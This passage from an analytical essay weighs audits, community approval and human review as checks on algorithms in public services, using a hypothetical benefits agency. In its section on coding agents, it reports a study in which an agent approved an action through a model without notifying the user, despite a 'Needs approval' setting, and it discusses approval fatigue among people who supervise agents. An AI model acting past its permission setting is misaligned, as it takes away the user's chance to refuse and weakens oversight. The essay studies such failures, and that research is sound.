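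An audit of *outcomes* would find them, because it examines what happened to people. It needs a stated standard, and the choice of standard can decide the result. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of an American system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black people were more than twice as likely as white people to be rated medium or high risk. The system's developers replied that Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at broadly the same rate. Both statements could be true, and Cobbe and colleagues note that a system can't in practice satisfy both ideas of fairness. If an agency doesn't record which one it chose, the auditor has to guess.

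An audit of *controls* looks at the organisation's own arrangements for preventing and correcting errors. An article on the legal news site Mondaq distinguishes the stated control, the mechanism that makes it work, and the evidence that it did work. "A caseworker reviews every rejection" is a stated control. To judge its design, the auditor asks whether it could work if everyone followed it. Two caseworkers with less than two minutes per claim probably couldn't do this, however conscientious they were. If the agency hired eight more, the design might be sound, but the auditor would still need evidence beyond signatures that the caseworkers opened the payslips and sometimes overrode the software.

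Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes safety decisions, because tests of one model can miss risks that arise elsewhere. They also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. If the benefits agency installs model 3.3 in July, an outcome audit of model 3.2 may no longer apply.

### How many files to open

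Checking a claim against later earnings takes time, so the auditor may look at only a sample. If a share *p* of the files is faulty, each file she draws at random has a 1 − *p* chance of being sound. The chance that all *n* files in her sample are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one faulty file is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 100 irregular-income errors make up 1% of the agency's 10,000 monthly claims. If the auditor draws 50 files from all the claims, she has a 39% chance of including at least one of these errors. But the errors make up 10% of the 1,000 irregular-income claims, so drawing 50 files from that group gives her a 99% chance. She would need about 460 files from the whole month to do as well. These figures assume that she recognises a faulty file when she sees it, which in this case requires knowing the claimants' later earnings.

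The auditor needs to know which group to examine. She might learn this from a run of appeals or from a caseworker who suspects a problem. She could also have a computer compare error rates for every group in the log, if the agency has outcomes for enough claims. But the more groups she compares, the more likely one is to look bad by chance, so she would need to test any surprising result on new files.

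One faulty file doesn't establish a pattern either. The software also made 100 scattered mistakes that month, and this file might contain one of them, so she has to compare error rates. If the scattered mistakes fall evenly across all claims, about 11% of irregular-income claims contain an error, compared with 1% of the others. Suppose she draws 50 files from each group and finds five errors among the irregular-income claims and one among the rest. If income type made no difference, a split at least this unfavourable to the irregular-income group would still occur about one time in ten. With 200 files from each group, she could expect around 22 errors against two, a split that would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

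Even then, she would know only that the rates differ. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail shows the order of events without showing that one caused another. Claims from people with irregular income might be difficult for human caseworkers too. The auditor could check whether the software is causing the difference by looking at the forecasts, or at the error rate before the agency bought the software.

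### Repair after the fact

The case for audits depends on people being able to repair harm they discover late. If the auditor reports in September, the agency can pay the 100 claimants what it owed them in May, but the money may not make up for what they lost while they waited. Late discovery can still protect future claimants, and it may be good enough when losses are small and reversible.

The case for audits also depends on someone with power acting on what the auditor finds. In Brazil, audits reduced corruption mainly in municipalities with a judicial district, where prosecution was a more realistic threat. J-PAL reports that, in the researchers' model, the threat of legal action accounted for nearly 72% of the reduction. Cobbe and colleagues likewise accept that records have limited effect unless someone can hold an organisation to account and control what it does. The auditor at the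 benefits agency can recommend that it stop using the forecasts, but if she cannot require this, the decision may fall to the director who bought the software.

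## The case for giving affected communities the decision

Some writers would require public approval before an agency uses an algorithm at all, which would take the decision away from people like the benefits agency's director. Green (2022) proposes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after surveying 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight. Of these, 23 are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten concern American tools that score risk in criminal justice and child protection. He uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgment at the moment the software produces an output.

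Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, for instance by encouraging staff to override a risk score they think is wrong. Seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

Green concludes from research on people who work with algorithms that reviewers can't reliably do what these policies require. He argues that the policies also cause harm, because they reassure the public about systems that agencies shouldn't be using and move the blame from leaders to staff. In Detroit, for example, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people operating it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies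 responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

Better reviewers wouldn't fix this second flaw. Even if every caseworker applied the missed-appointments rule perfectly, 300 people would still lose their payment, and the agency could defend the rule by pointing to how carefully its staff applied it.

### From failed reviewers to public approval

Green's alternative has two stages. In the first, the agency publishes a written case for the algorithm. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, no matter how accurate the software became. For the rest, the agency has to show that the software is reliable and suits the decision. Green would give software a smaller role the more a decision depends on weighing one person's circumstances. If staff will work with the algorithm, the agency also needs evidence that they can use it well. Green suggests experiments with lay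 people, then with the staff, and monitoring after the agency adopts the system.

In the second stage, the public or a "democratically accountable body" must approve the agency's case before the agency can go ahead. For cities, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts can check whether the agency took the comments seriously. But the agency still makes the decision, so this procedure is a form of consultation and falls short of the approval Green asks for.

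Reviewers' failures support the first stage much better than the second. If caseworkers can't catch the software's mistakes, somebody should demand proof that it works before the agency relies on it. But an expert regulator could do that, much as medicines regulators demand trials before a drug goes on sale. Residents have no special ability to judge whether an earnings forecast is accurate. And if they refuse the software, the claims go back to caseworkers, who also make mistakes.

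The case for public approval also depends on the premise that adopting an algorithm involves choices on which experts have no special authority. Green gives an example. Caseworkers and other front-line officials have to treat everyone alike while making allowances for individual circumstances, and he cites the view that there is no "objective" way to balance the two. Software tends to shift the balance towards uniform rules.

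He also argues that agencies and companies often ignore the public unless it has real authority. When the European Commission was drafting the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations called for bans on several uses of AI. The Commission's proposal allowed most of those uses and labelled them "high-risk". This is weak evidence, because a coalition of organisations isn't the public, and elected politicians could still amend the proposal.

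Elections also complicate Green's argument. The missed-appointments rule may come from a minister who answers to parliament, in which case a democratically accountable body has already approved it. Supporters of community decisions have to explain why people under the rule should get a say beyond their vote.

### What gives affected people a special claim

One argument for giving affected communities the decision is that they know about harms that the system's operators don't see. *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea partly from Jane Jacobs, who argued in 1961 that planners damaged American neighbourhoods by ignoring what residents knew. At a benefits agency, for example, claimants may know that appointment letters often arrive after the appointment, or that no bus reaches the office before ten, while the agency's records show only that someone failed to appear.

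Mushkani and colleagues reviewed nine participatory projects. In one, WeBuildAI, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for sharing out donations. When researchers tested it on past data, it gave organisations in poorer areas with little access to food a higher priority than human allocators had. The participants also said they trusted and understood the process better. But they were helping to build a system, and the result doesn't show that they needed the power to refuse one. The agency could likewise learn about the late letters just by asking claimants.

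In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) see a stronger moral case for handing over a decision when it harms or benefits other people, they can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. These conditions support transferring power, not only holding a conversation. When the agency stops a payment, the director loses nothing, and the claimant can't take her claim to a competing agency. Taxpayers can't opt out of paying for the scheme either, but each has far less at stake.

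The other explanation concerns the system's purpose, which it is not the caseworker's or the auditor's job to question. If claimants could refuse the software, the agency would have to change the appointments rule to get their consent, or do without the software. It might then go back to enforcing the same rule by hand, so claimants could influence that purpose only if they could also set conditions on the rule.

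### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein's eight-rung ladder helps to separate a power like this from weaker forms of participation. On the lowest two rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" people without giving them any influence. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people may receive information, give their views or sit on a committee, but officials keep the decision. Arnstein called these three rungs tokenism. Citizens share the decision or make it themselves only on the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Mushkani and colleagues report that AI projects usually leave users at informing or consultation at best.

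The ladder ranks how much power people have, not how well they use it. A badly informed panel with full control could make a worse decision than an agency that listened carefully. The ladder also leaves out who chooses the question. An agency could give residents a binding vote on the wording of its rejection letters and never ask them about the appointments rule.

### Who would decide, and with what force

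The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, describe how recent American and European laws have moved towards involving "impacted stakeholders", the groups that AI and data systems affect. They want the law to give these groups rights, including a right to contest a system as a group. The 100 people with irregular income could then bring one challenge instead of 100 appeals. Somebody else would still rule on that challenge, so the group would have no power to refuse the system.

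Mushkani and colleagues go further, proposing a "Right to AI" that would let communities shape a system's aims, its use of data and the risks it may take, from design through to audit. Their own ladder has four tiers, in which people act as consumers, give feedback to a company, rely on government regulation or, at the top, control the system through bodies such as citizen assemblies and local data trusts. The practical steps they propose are more modest, with cities and their partners setting up local AI councils that advise at first and may gain decision-making authority "over time". Mushkani and colleagues don't say what would oblige a city to hand over that authority.

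Ovadya and colleagues describe the steps in between in their Democracy Levels framework. They usually assume a panel that represents the population and is chosen by lottery. The framework applies to companies and regulators as well as government agencies. The table applies the levels to the missed-appointments rule.

| Level | What the panel does | What the agency still controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because there is no panel | Everything |
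| 1 | Makes recommendations | Whether to ask, what to ask and what to do with the answer |
| 2 | Writes a rule that takes effect by default | Whether to ask, and a power to amend or reject the rule by a process fixed in advance |
| 3 | Writes a rule that binds the agency if it is feasible | Whether to ask, and about what |
| 4 | Makes binding rules whenever a set event occurs, such as a jump in stopped payments | The choice of events and subjects, made in advance |
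| 5 | Belongs to a system of democratic bodies that also decide when and how to hold panels | Nothing within the area it has handed over |

At level 2, the agency holds a veto over the community, which reverses the arrangement Green wants. Level 3 removes that veto, but the agency can avoid an unwelcome answer by not asking the community. Claimants can rely on a hearing only at level 4 and above.

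The company examples in the paper are mostly at level 1. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, invited a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge principles for a model. It trained a research model on these principles and used one of them in a model it released. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues put at level 4, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. A body can therefore have a lot of power without being democratic. The framework has a separate checklist for how representative, well informed and resistant to manipulation a process is.

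Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, designs a Participation Ledger for systems already in use. It links each contribution from the public to a change in the system and to a test that can be repeated on later versions. Suppose residents complain that an image generator for city planning leaves out wheelchair-accessible paths. The developers fix the fault and add a test for it. If a later version fails the test, an authorised community steward can issue a "Capability Voucher" asking the city to pause that function until it is repaired.

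The voucher works only inside an organisation that has agreed to be bound by it, or through that organisation's contracts with its suppliers. Mushkani says the ledger is "not a legal instrument", and he reports no long-term use of it. He shows why someone might want one by examining the public documents of four participatory urban projects, including some of his own. Only one set out how it paid participants, and none fully documented which contributions had led to which changes.

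*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a power to halt the transfer or deployment of AI research when there is a credible risk of military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or a breach of international law. The paper calls this an "institutional veto", but it works as a decision right because it binds a whole institution before anyone uses the research. Universities could write it into their licences, and funders could make it a condition of grants. The veto would have defined triggers, appeals and protection against retaliation.

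Sahoo and colleagues say that affected communities should hold this power directly. But the committee in their sample grant condition would need only two community representatives, along with two academics and an ethics or policy expert. If the committee had only those five members and decided by majority, the other three could outvote the community representatives every time.

They support the proposal with a simple model. If responsibility passes along a chain of *n* people, each of whom cooperates with probability α, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α*ⁿ*⁻¹/*n*. With their default values of six people and 0.95, the share is about 13%. They assume that a veto raises it to 100%, so the model isn't evidence for the improvement. Their historical evidence is better. American research ethics boards have to approve studies on human subjects in advance, under rules that followed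 the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The boards show that institutions can accept a binding refusal, but scientists and other professionals also sit on them, so they don't show that affected people should hold the power alone.

### Objections to a binding community decision

All these proposals require someone to decide who belongs to the community. Suppose one adult in 20 in the agency's town claims the benefit. A council elected by the whole town might pay claimants little attention. A panel of 50 residents chosen by lottery would include two or three claimants on average, with about an 8% chance of including none. The organisers could reserve half the seats for claimants, but they would then be deciding how much claimants' interests should count relative to everyone else's. In the Democracy Levels framework, the population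 is one of the inputs to a process, so someone has to define it before the panel meets.

Affected people also disagree with one another. In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis on Montreal (Mushkani, 2026), 28 residents rated and ranked pictures of streets and discussed them in small groups. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria without ending their disagreements. They agreed more about features they could see than about whether a street was inclusive. A community that has to give one answer therefore needs a voting rule, and some of the people affected will be outvoted.

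Organised groups may also take over the process. People with time, money or a strong grievance are more likely to turn up, and a software company could pay for a campaign in its favour. Mushkani and colleagues accept that well-funded institutions can dominate the agenda, and Sahoo and colleagues list capture among the risks of their veto. Choosing members by lottery makes a panel harder to pack, but it gives less protection against influence from whoever writes the question and chooses the experts who brief the members. Ovadya and colleagues say outside specialists often run such processes, and several of them work for organisations that promote or provide these services.

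Critics also doubt that residents have the expertise to judge software. Mushkani and colleagues reply that in fields such as medicine and aviation, communities could set the values and objectives while specialists handled technical details. This division works for many questions, such as which programming language to use, but some technical settings are also choices about values. When the agency sets the error rate it will accept for people with irregular income, it decides how many of them will wrongly lose their payments in exchange for faster decisions for others. A panel could make that choice, but it would depend on experts to point out the choice and explain its consequences.

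Participation takes work, and the people with the most at stake often have the least time for it. In Montreal, 18 people made more than 42,000 comparisons of computer-generated images to teach an image generator what residents value. When residents later compared its output with the original model's, they preferred the new version 700 times and the old one 300 times, and had no preference 1,100 times. The project paid its participants. Mushkani's ledger would also give people credits whenever a test they had contributed proved useful again, and an organisation could turn those credits into payment. He warns that payment can reward poor contributions or pressure people into taking part. Small paid panels, used only for important decisions, would lighten the burden, but most of the people affected would have no direct part in the decision.

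The hardest objection is that a majority may approve of harm to a minority. Most of the town might like the missed-appointments rule, and a vote would give it a legitimacy it lacked when the director imposed it. Green's "red lines" are the best reply in these proposals, because they rule out some uses before anyone votes. They protect people from violations of fundamental rights, but a harsh benefits rule may not violate those rights. Sahoo and colleagues would let the affected minority block a project. That would protect claimants from the rest of the town, but it would also let a minority block a fraud check that most people reasonably want. Under either proposal, courts would still need the power to overrule the community.

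Finally, many systems are used in more than one community. If 40 towns use the same benefits software, one town's refusal protects its own claimants but leaves the software unchanged elsewhere. If each town sets its own conditions, people in identical circumstances may get different results in different towns. Mushkani and colleagues answer that local decisions can supplement national standards. This suits software that each town can adjust, but not a general-purpose model that a company trains abroad. Ovadya and colleagues think that a panel could represent a country or even the world, and they want AI companies to use such panels. But a company that agreed to be bound by a panel's decisions would still have to make its promise enforceable.

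### Contesting the decision afterwards

Requiring approval in advance also delays useful systems, and Ovadya and colleagues admit that democratic processes can be very slow. In *Contesting the Public Interest in AI Governance* (2024), Tegan Cohen and Nicolas Suzor instead favour letting people contest decisions collectively after they are made. The benefits agency could then start using its software without a vote, and claimants could challenge it together once they saw what it did.

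This answers several of the objections. Residents wouldn't have to study every system an agency wanted to buy, and nobody would have to define the community in advance, because the people the system had harmed could come forward. They would also know more than a panel could know before the system was adopted. Perhaps nobody would think to ask about late appointment letters until 300 people had lost their payment.

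Those 300 people would, however, have to go without the money while they organised a challenge. By then the agency would also have paid for the software and trained its staff to use it, so it would be more reluctant to give it up. If the challengers could complain only that the agency had broken the law or misapplied its own rule, they would lose, because the missed-appointments rule is lawful and the software applied it correctly. To contest the purpose, they would need a right to challenge the rule itself before someone with the power to change it.

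## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

A reviewer who can overturn a system's decisions may correct its errors, but she may also overturn decisions that were right. Suppose the system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. The reviewer catches a share *s* of these errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. Her veto reduces the number of errors only if

*s* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

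At the benefits agency, the software gets 200 of its 10,000 monthly claims wrong, so *e* is 2%. The errors are the 100 scattered mistakes and the 100 wrongful rejections of people with irregular income. The 300 decisions to stop someone's payment over a missed appointment count as correct here, because the software applied the agency's harsh rule as intended.

Suppose a caseworker reviews every claim. She catches 60 of the scattered errors but only 10 of the systematic ones, which look plausible in a single file. She has corrected 70 of the 200 errors, so *s* is 35%. If she also wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, she adds 98 errors, and the agency ends the month with 228 errors instead of 200. Her review leaves the total unchanged when *f* is 70 ÷ 9,800, or about 0.71%, which is one wrong override for every 140 correct decisions.

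Better software makes her job harder. If the agency halves the error rate to 1% and she still catches 35% of the errors, the break-even *f* falls to about 0.35%.

This calculation assumes that all errors do equal harm, but a claimant who is wrongly rejected may lose her flat, while a wrongful payment costs the agency money that it may recover. If each error the caseworker catches would have done twice as much harm as each error she adds, the break-even value doubles to about 1.4%. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a reviewer could meet their standard while increasing the number of errors.

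### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a caseworker with a veto does.

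On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages as a fraction of the spread in individual results. Statisticians usually call an effect of this size small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to −0.07. The combination did better than people working alone, by 0.64. The AI therefore helped the people, but using only the better of the two would have been more accurate on average.

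Whether people or the AI are better at the task matters a great deal for a veto. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice.

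By the break-even calculation, people who judged the hotel reviews must have added about four more errors per 100 reviews than they removed. People who classified the birds cut the errors from 27 per 100 to 10. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but didn't directly test, that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the machine. If this is right, the benefits agency has a problem, because it probably bought the software expecting it to do better than its staff.

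Wilson and colleagues infer from these results that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes, which goes further than the evidence. The loss is relative to the AI working alone, so a caseworker who makes a very good model's decisions worse may still produce better decisions than she did with a mediocre model. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people most where it outperformed them.

The meta-analysis also found that two popular aids for reviewers, explanations of the AI's output and statements of its confidence, had no significant effect on the combined performance. The EDPS recommends both. The pooled result doesn't rule out that some explanations help, especially since the experiments varied so much, but an agency shouldn't assume that adding a confidence score will make its caseworkers more careful.

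These experiments used AI systems from before mid-2023, so they can't show whether a current model outperforms a caseworker. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards for oversight: a person may take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues measured the third, which is a demanding test, and excluded tasks that either people or the AI couldn't do alone.

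### Judges, child-welfare staff and radiologists

In many American courts, judges deciding on bail see a score that estimates the risk of releasing the defendant, and they can override the recommendation based on it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated whether these overrides made decisions more accurate. This is difficult because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. They concluded that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the others seemed to overreact to striking events.

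*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports different results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial compared cases in which the judge received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which the judge did not. The recommendations didn't make cash bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. The two studies used different courts, tools and methods, so neither settles whether judges in general should have a veto. Both also measure accuracy by what defendants later did, which leaves out the other considerations that Tasioulas thinks a bail decision should weigh.

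The best evidence that staff can catch a machine's errors on the job comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate, and a technical fault made the software display wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They knew what the caller had said and could look at records about the family, so they had grounds to doubt a score that didn't fit. The study measured whether staff followed the score, so it can't show how many children their overrides protected.

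The EDPS cites a 2023 laboratory study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues as an example of automation bias. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. They could see the images and form their own view, but their accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. *Automation Bias in Mammography* reports that the most experienced readers rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

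### Why some reviewers do better than others

The hotline staff had information that the score didn't contain, while the radiologists were looking at the same image as the supposed AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but the clinical history did. These radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray and could share the same mistake.

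This fits the finding about bail judges and supports the argument that reviewers are useful when they have facts the system never received. It also means that many experiments test that argument poorly. If participants see only a photograph that the AI has already seen, the experiment can't test whether a phone call from a claimant would have changed the result.

Feedback may explain some of the remaining difference. A judge hears when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can tell her that a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Caseworkers at the benefits agency may likewise hear about a payment to someone who wasn't eligible, but they never hear about a wrongly rejected claimant who doesn't appeal. They could review thousands of claims without learning which of their overrides were right.

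Reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for particular objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that this happened because the volunteers had become less willing to report an object, not because they had become worse at seeing one.

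So *s* and *f* probably move together. A caseworker who rarely sees an error will need stronger evidence before she overrides a decision, so she misses more errors but also overturns fewer correct decisions. An agency that installs better software can't assume she will still catch 35% of its mistakes. It also can't assume that a high catch rate from a laboratory where the AI was wrong 25% of the time will hold when the AI is wrong 2% of the time.

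Time matters as well, but extra minutes can't help a reviewer who has nothing to check the output against.

### People who approve the actions of AI agents

The newest evidence concerns AI agents, and most of it comes from programmers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on AI oversight consists of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks, or of concepts and frameworks. Records of how people use coding agents at work provide some of the missing evidence from real use.

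Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

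To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

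This is a direct measurement of *s*, which few field studies can offer, but it has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk. People who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue doesn't explain the whole drop. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check that it sells as part of its product. Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the testers refused, so *f* can't be calculated from the published figures.

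Counting errors would be misleading for this kind of veto anyway. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands would wrongly refuse as many commands as she rightly refused if she rejected just one safe command in about 7,300. But refusing a safe command usually delays work by a minute, while approving a dangerous one could destroy a week's work. A veto that adds many small delays might still be worth having if it prevented enough damage. Anthropic accepted in the earlier article that switching from careful manual approval to its automated check is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

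Users check some requests more carefully than others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command. Plans are easier to judge against what users wanted, and users see fewer of them. But users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

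Many users stop approving each action. In Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people approve less as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose over the same range of experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.

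Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop checking every step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but not every interruption catches an error. Anthropic used Claude to sort interruptions by reason and found that about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. A user who no longer sees each command before it runs also loses the chance to stop a fast, irreversible one.

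Data from outside the company give a similar interruption rate. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who used several coding agents, though about 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but pushed back against its output in 45.7%, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure. The developers all chose to publish their session logs, so they may be more careful or more enthusiastic than other developers.

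People can evidently catch many errors when the program visibly fails within minutes. They seem to do less well with faults that cause no immediate trouble, such as security holes and the irregular-income fault, where the person accepting the work sees nothing wrong. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code that developers accepted. Where the agent had written more than 99% of the code, it contained about 3.8 times as many new vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. Developers had kept a larger share of the agent's code in these sessions than in sessions where they wrote some of the code. Either the agent had done better work or the developers had looked less closely, and the data can't show which.

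Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies on how people check an agent's work from a record of its steps. With an ordinary display, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the answer. After trying other designs, the researchers tested a new one that made participants more confident in their decisions but didn't meaningfully improve their final accuracy. Seeing the steps gave participants useful context but could also give them a reason to trust a wrong answer. For a benefits agency, this suggests that caseworkers liking a new screen is weak evidence that it helps them catch errors.

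Agents sometimes act without giving the user a chance to refuse. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes had a model approve an action without notifying the user. In one case, it created an email draft this way. The researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, so users could neither approve nor deny its actions. A draft email does little harm, but users who think they approve every action may stop watching for unapproved ones.

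### Seconds per case

Reviewers in organisations often get much less time than reviewers in experiments. In 2023, ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed off on denials in batches. A program had first picked out claims where the test didn't match an approved diagnosis. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have read the patients' files, and their review was nominal.

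Staff may also have time to review decisions but rarely use their power to override them. For example, managers at Polish job centres discouraged overrides, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group in Warsaw, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that advisers changed the algorithm's category for fewer than 1% of people. Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to assess whether suspects were likely to reoffend. Officers made the final decision, but according to the EDPS, they frequently followed HART's recommendation. Observers worried that this made HART an automated decision-maker in practice, which the technology policy researcher Ben Wagner calls "quasi-automation".

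An override rate alone can't show whether reviewers are catching errors. At the benefits agency, 2% of the decisions are wrong, so a perfect caseworker would override 2% of them. A caseworker who overrode 200 files at random would have the same rate, but she would correct about four errors and add 196. Even a rate near zero might be acceptable if the software almost never made a mistake that staff could see. To interpret the rate, the agency needs to know the right answer for at least some cases.

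Wilson and colleagues want researchers to survey staff on how often they override or follow AI, and then watch them at work. They think a human with no evident effect on decisions is probably a case of humanwashing. Their suspicion is reasonable, but evidence of an effect isn't enough, because the effect can be harmful, as it is with the caseworker who adds 98 errors a month.

Targets can make reviewers even less likely to correct errors. Overriding a system's decision takes longer than accepting it, because the caseworker has to work out the right answer and explain it. A manager who expects 250 claims a day will notice when she falls behind, but may never notice a wrongful rejection that she lets through. Robodebt's internal targets created this incentive even though the scheme didn't use sophisticated AI.

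### Who takes the blame

Reviewers who miss an error can still be held responsible for the decision. Madeleine Elish developed the idea of the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name, using accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to take over, lost control of the plane. Public discussion focused on their mistakes, and Elish argued that it paid too little attention to how automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

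In 2018, a test car that Uber had equipped to drive itself hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the driver's inattention. It also criticised Uber for failing to supervise its drivers properly and to guard against the complacency that sets in when a machine does most of the driving.

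The driver shared the blame, since watching the road was her job, but Uber, unlike her, could have changed how it monitored its drivers. Gaube and colleagues think the most serious danger of badly designed oversight is that it gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, while everyone else believes someone is in control.

At the benefits agency, a caseworker with two minutes per claim would be in a similar position. The director could point to the caseworker's name on each of the 100 wrongful rejections, even though the director would have bought the software, decided the staffing and set the two-minute limit.

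### Testing the remedies

Suppose the benefits agency adds 50 invented claims with known mistakes to a caseworker's files, much as X-ray screening inserts fictional threats. If she catches 30, her catch rate for such mistakes is probably between 46% and 74%. The agency should also include claims that look odd but are correct. Otherwise it will learn how often she catches mistakes (*s*) but not how often she overrides correct results (*f*), and she may look better just by overriding more often.

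Seeding may improve performance too. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways of getting volunteers to report rare objects, and most failed. One that worked was to interrupt the search with short training periods in which the objects were common and volunteers got immediate feedback, which kept them more willing to report the rare objects afterwards. Searching pictures is different from reading benefit claims, but an agency could try this method cheaply. However, the agency can plant only the kinds of mistake it already knows about, which don't yet include the irregular-income forecasts.

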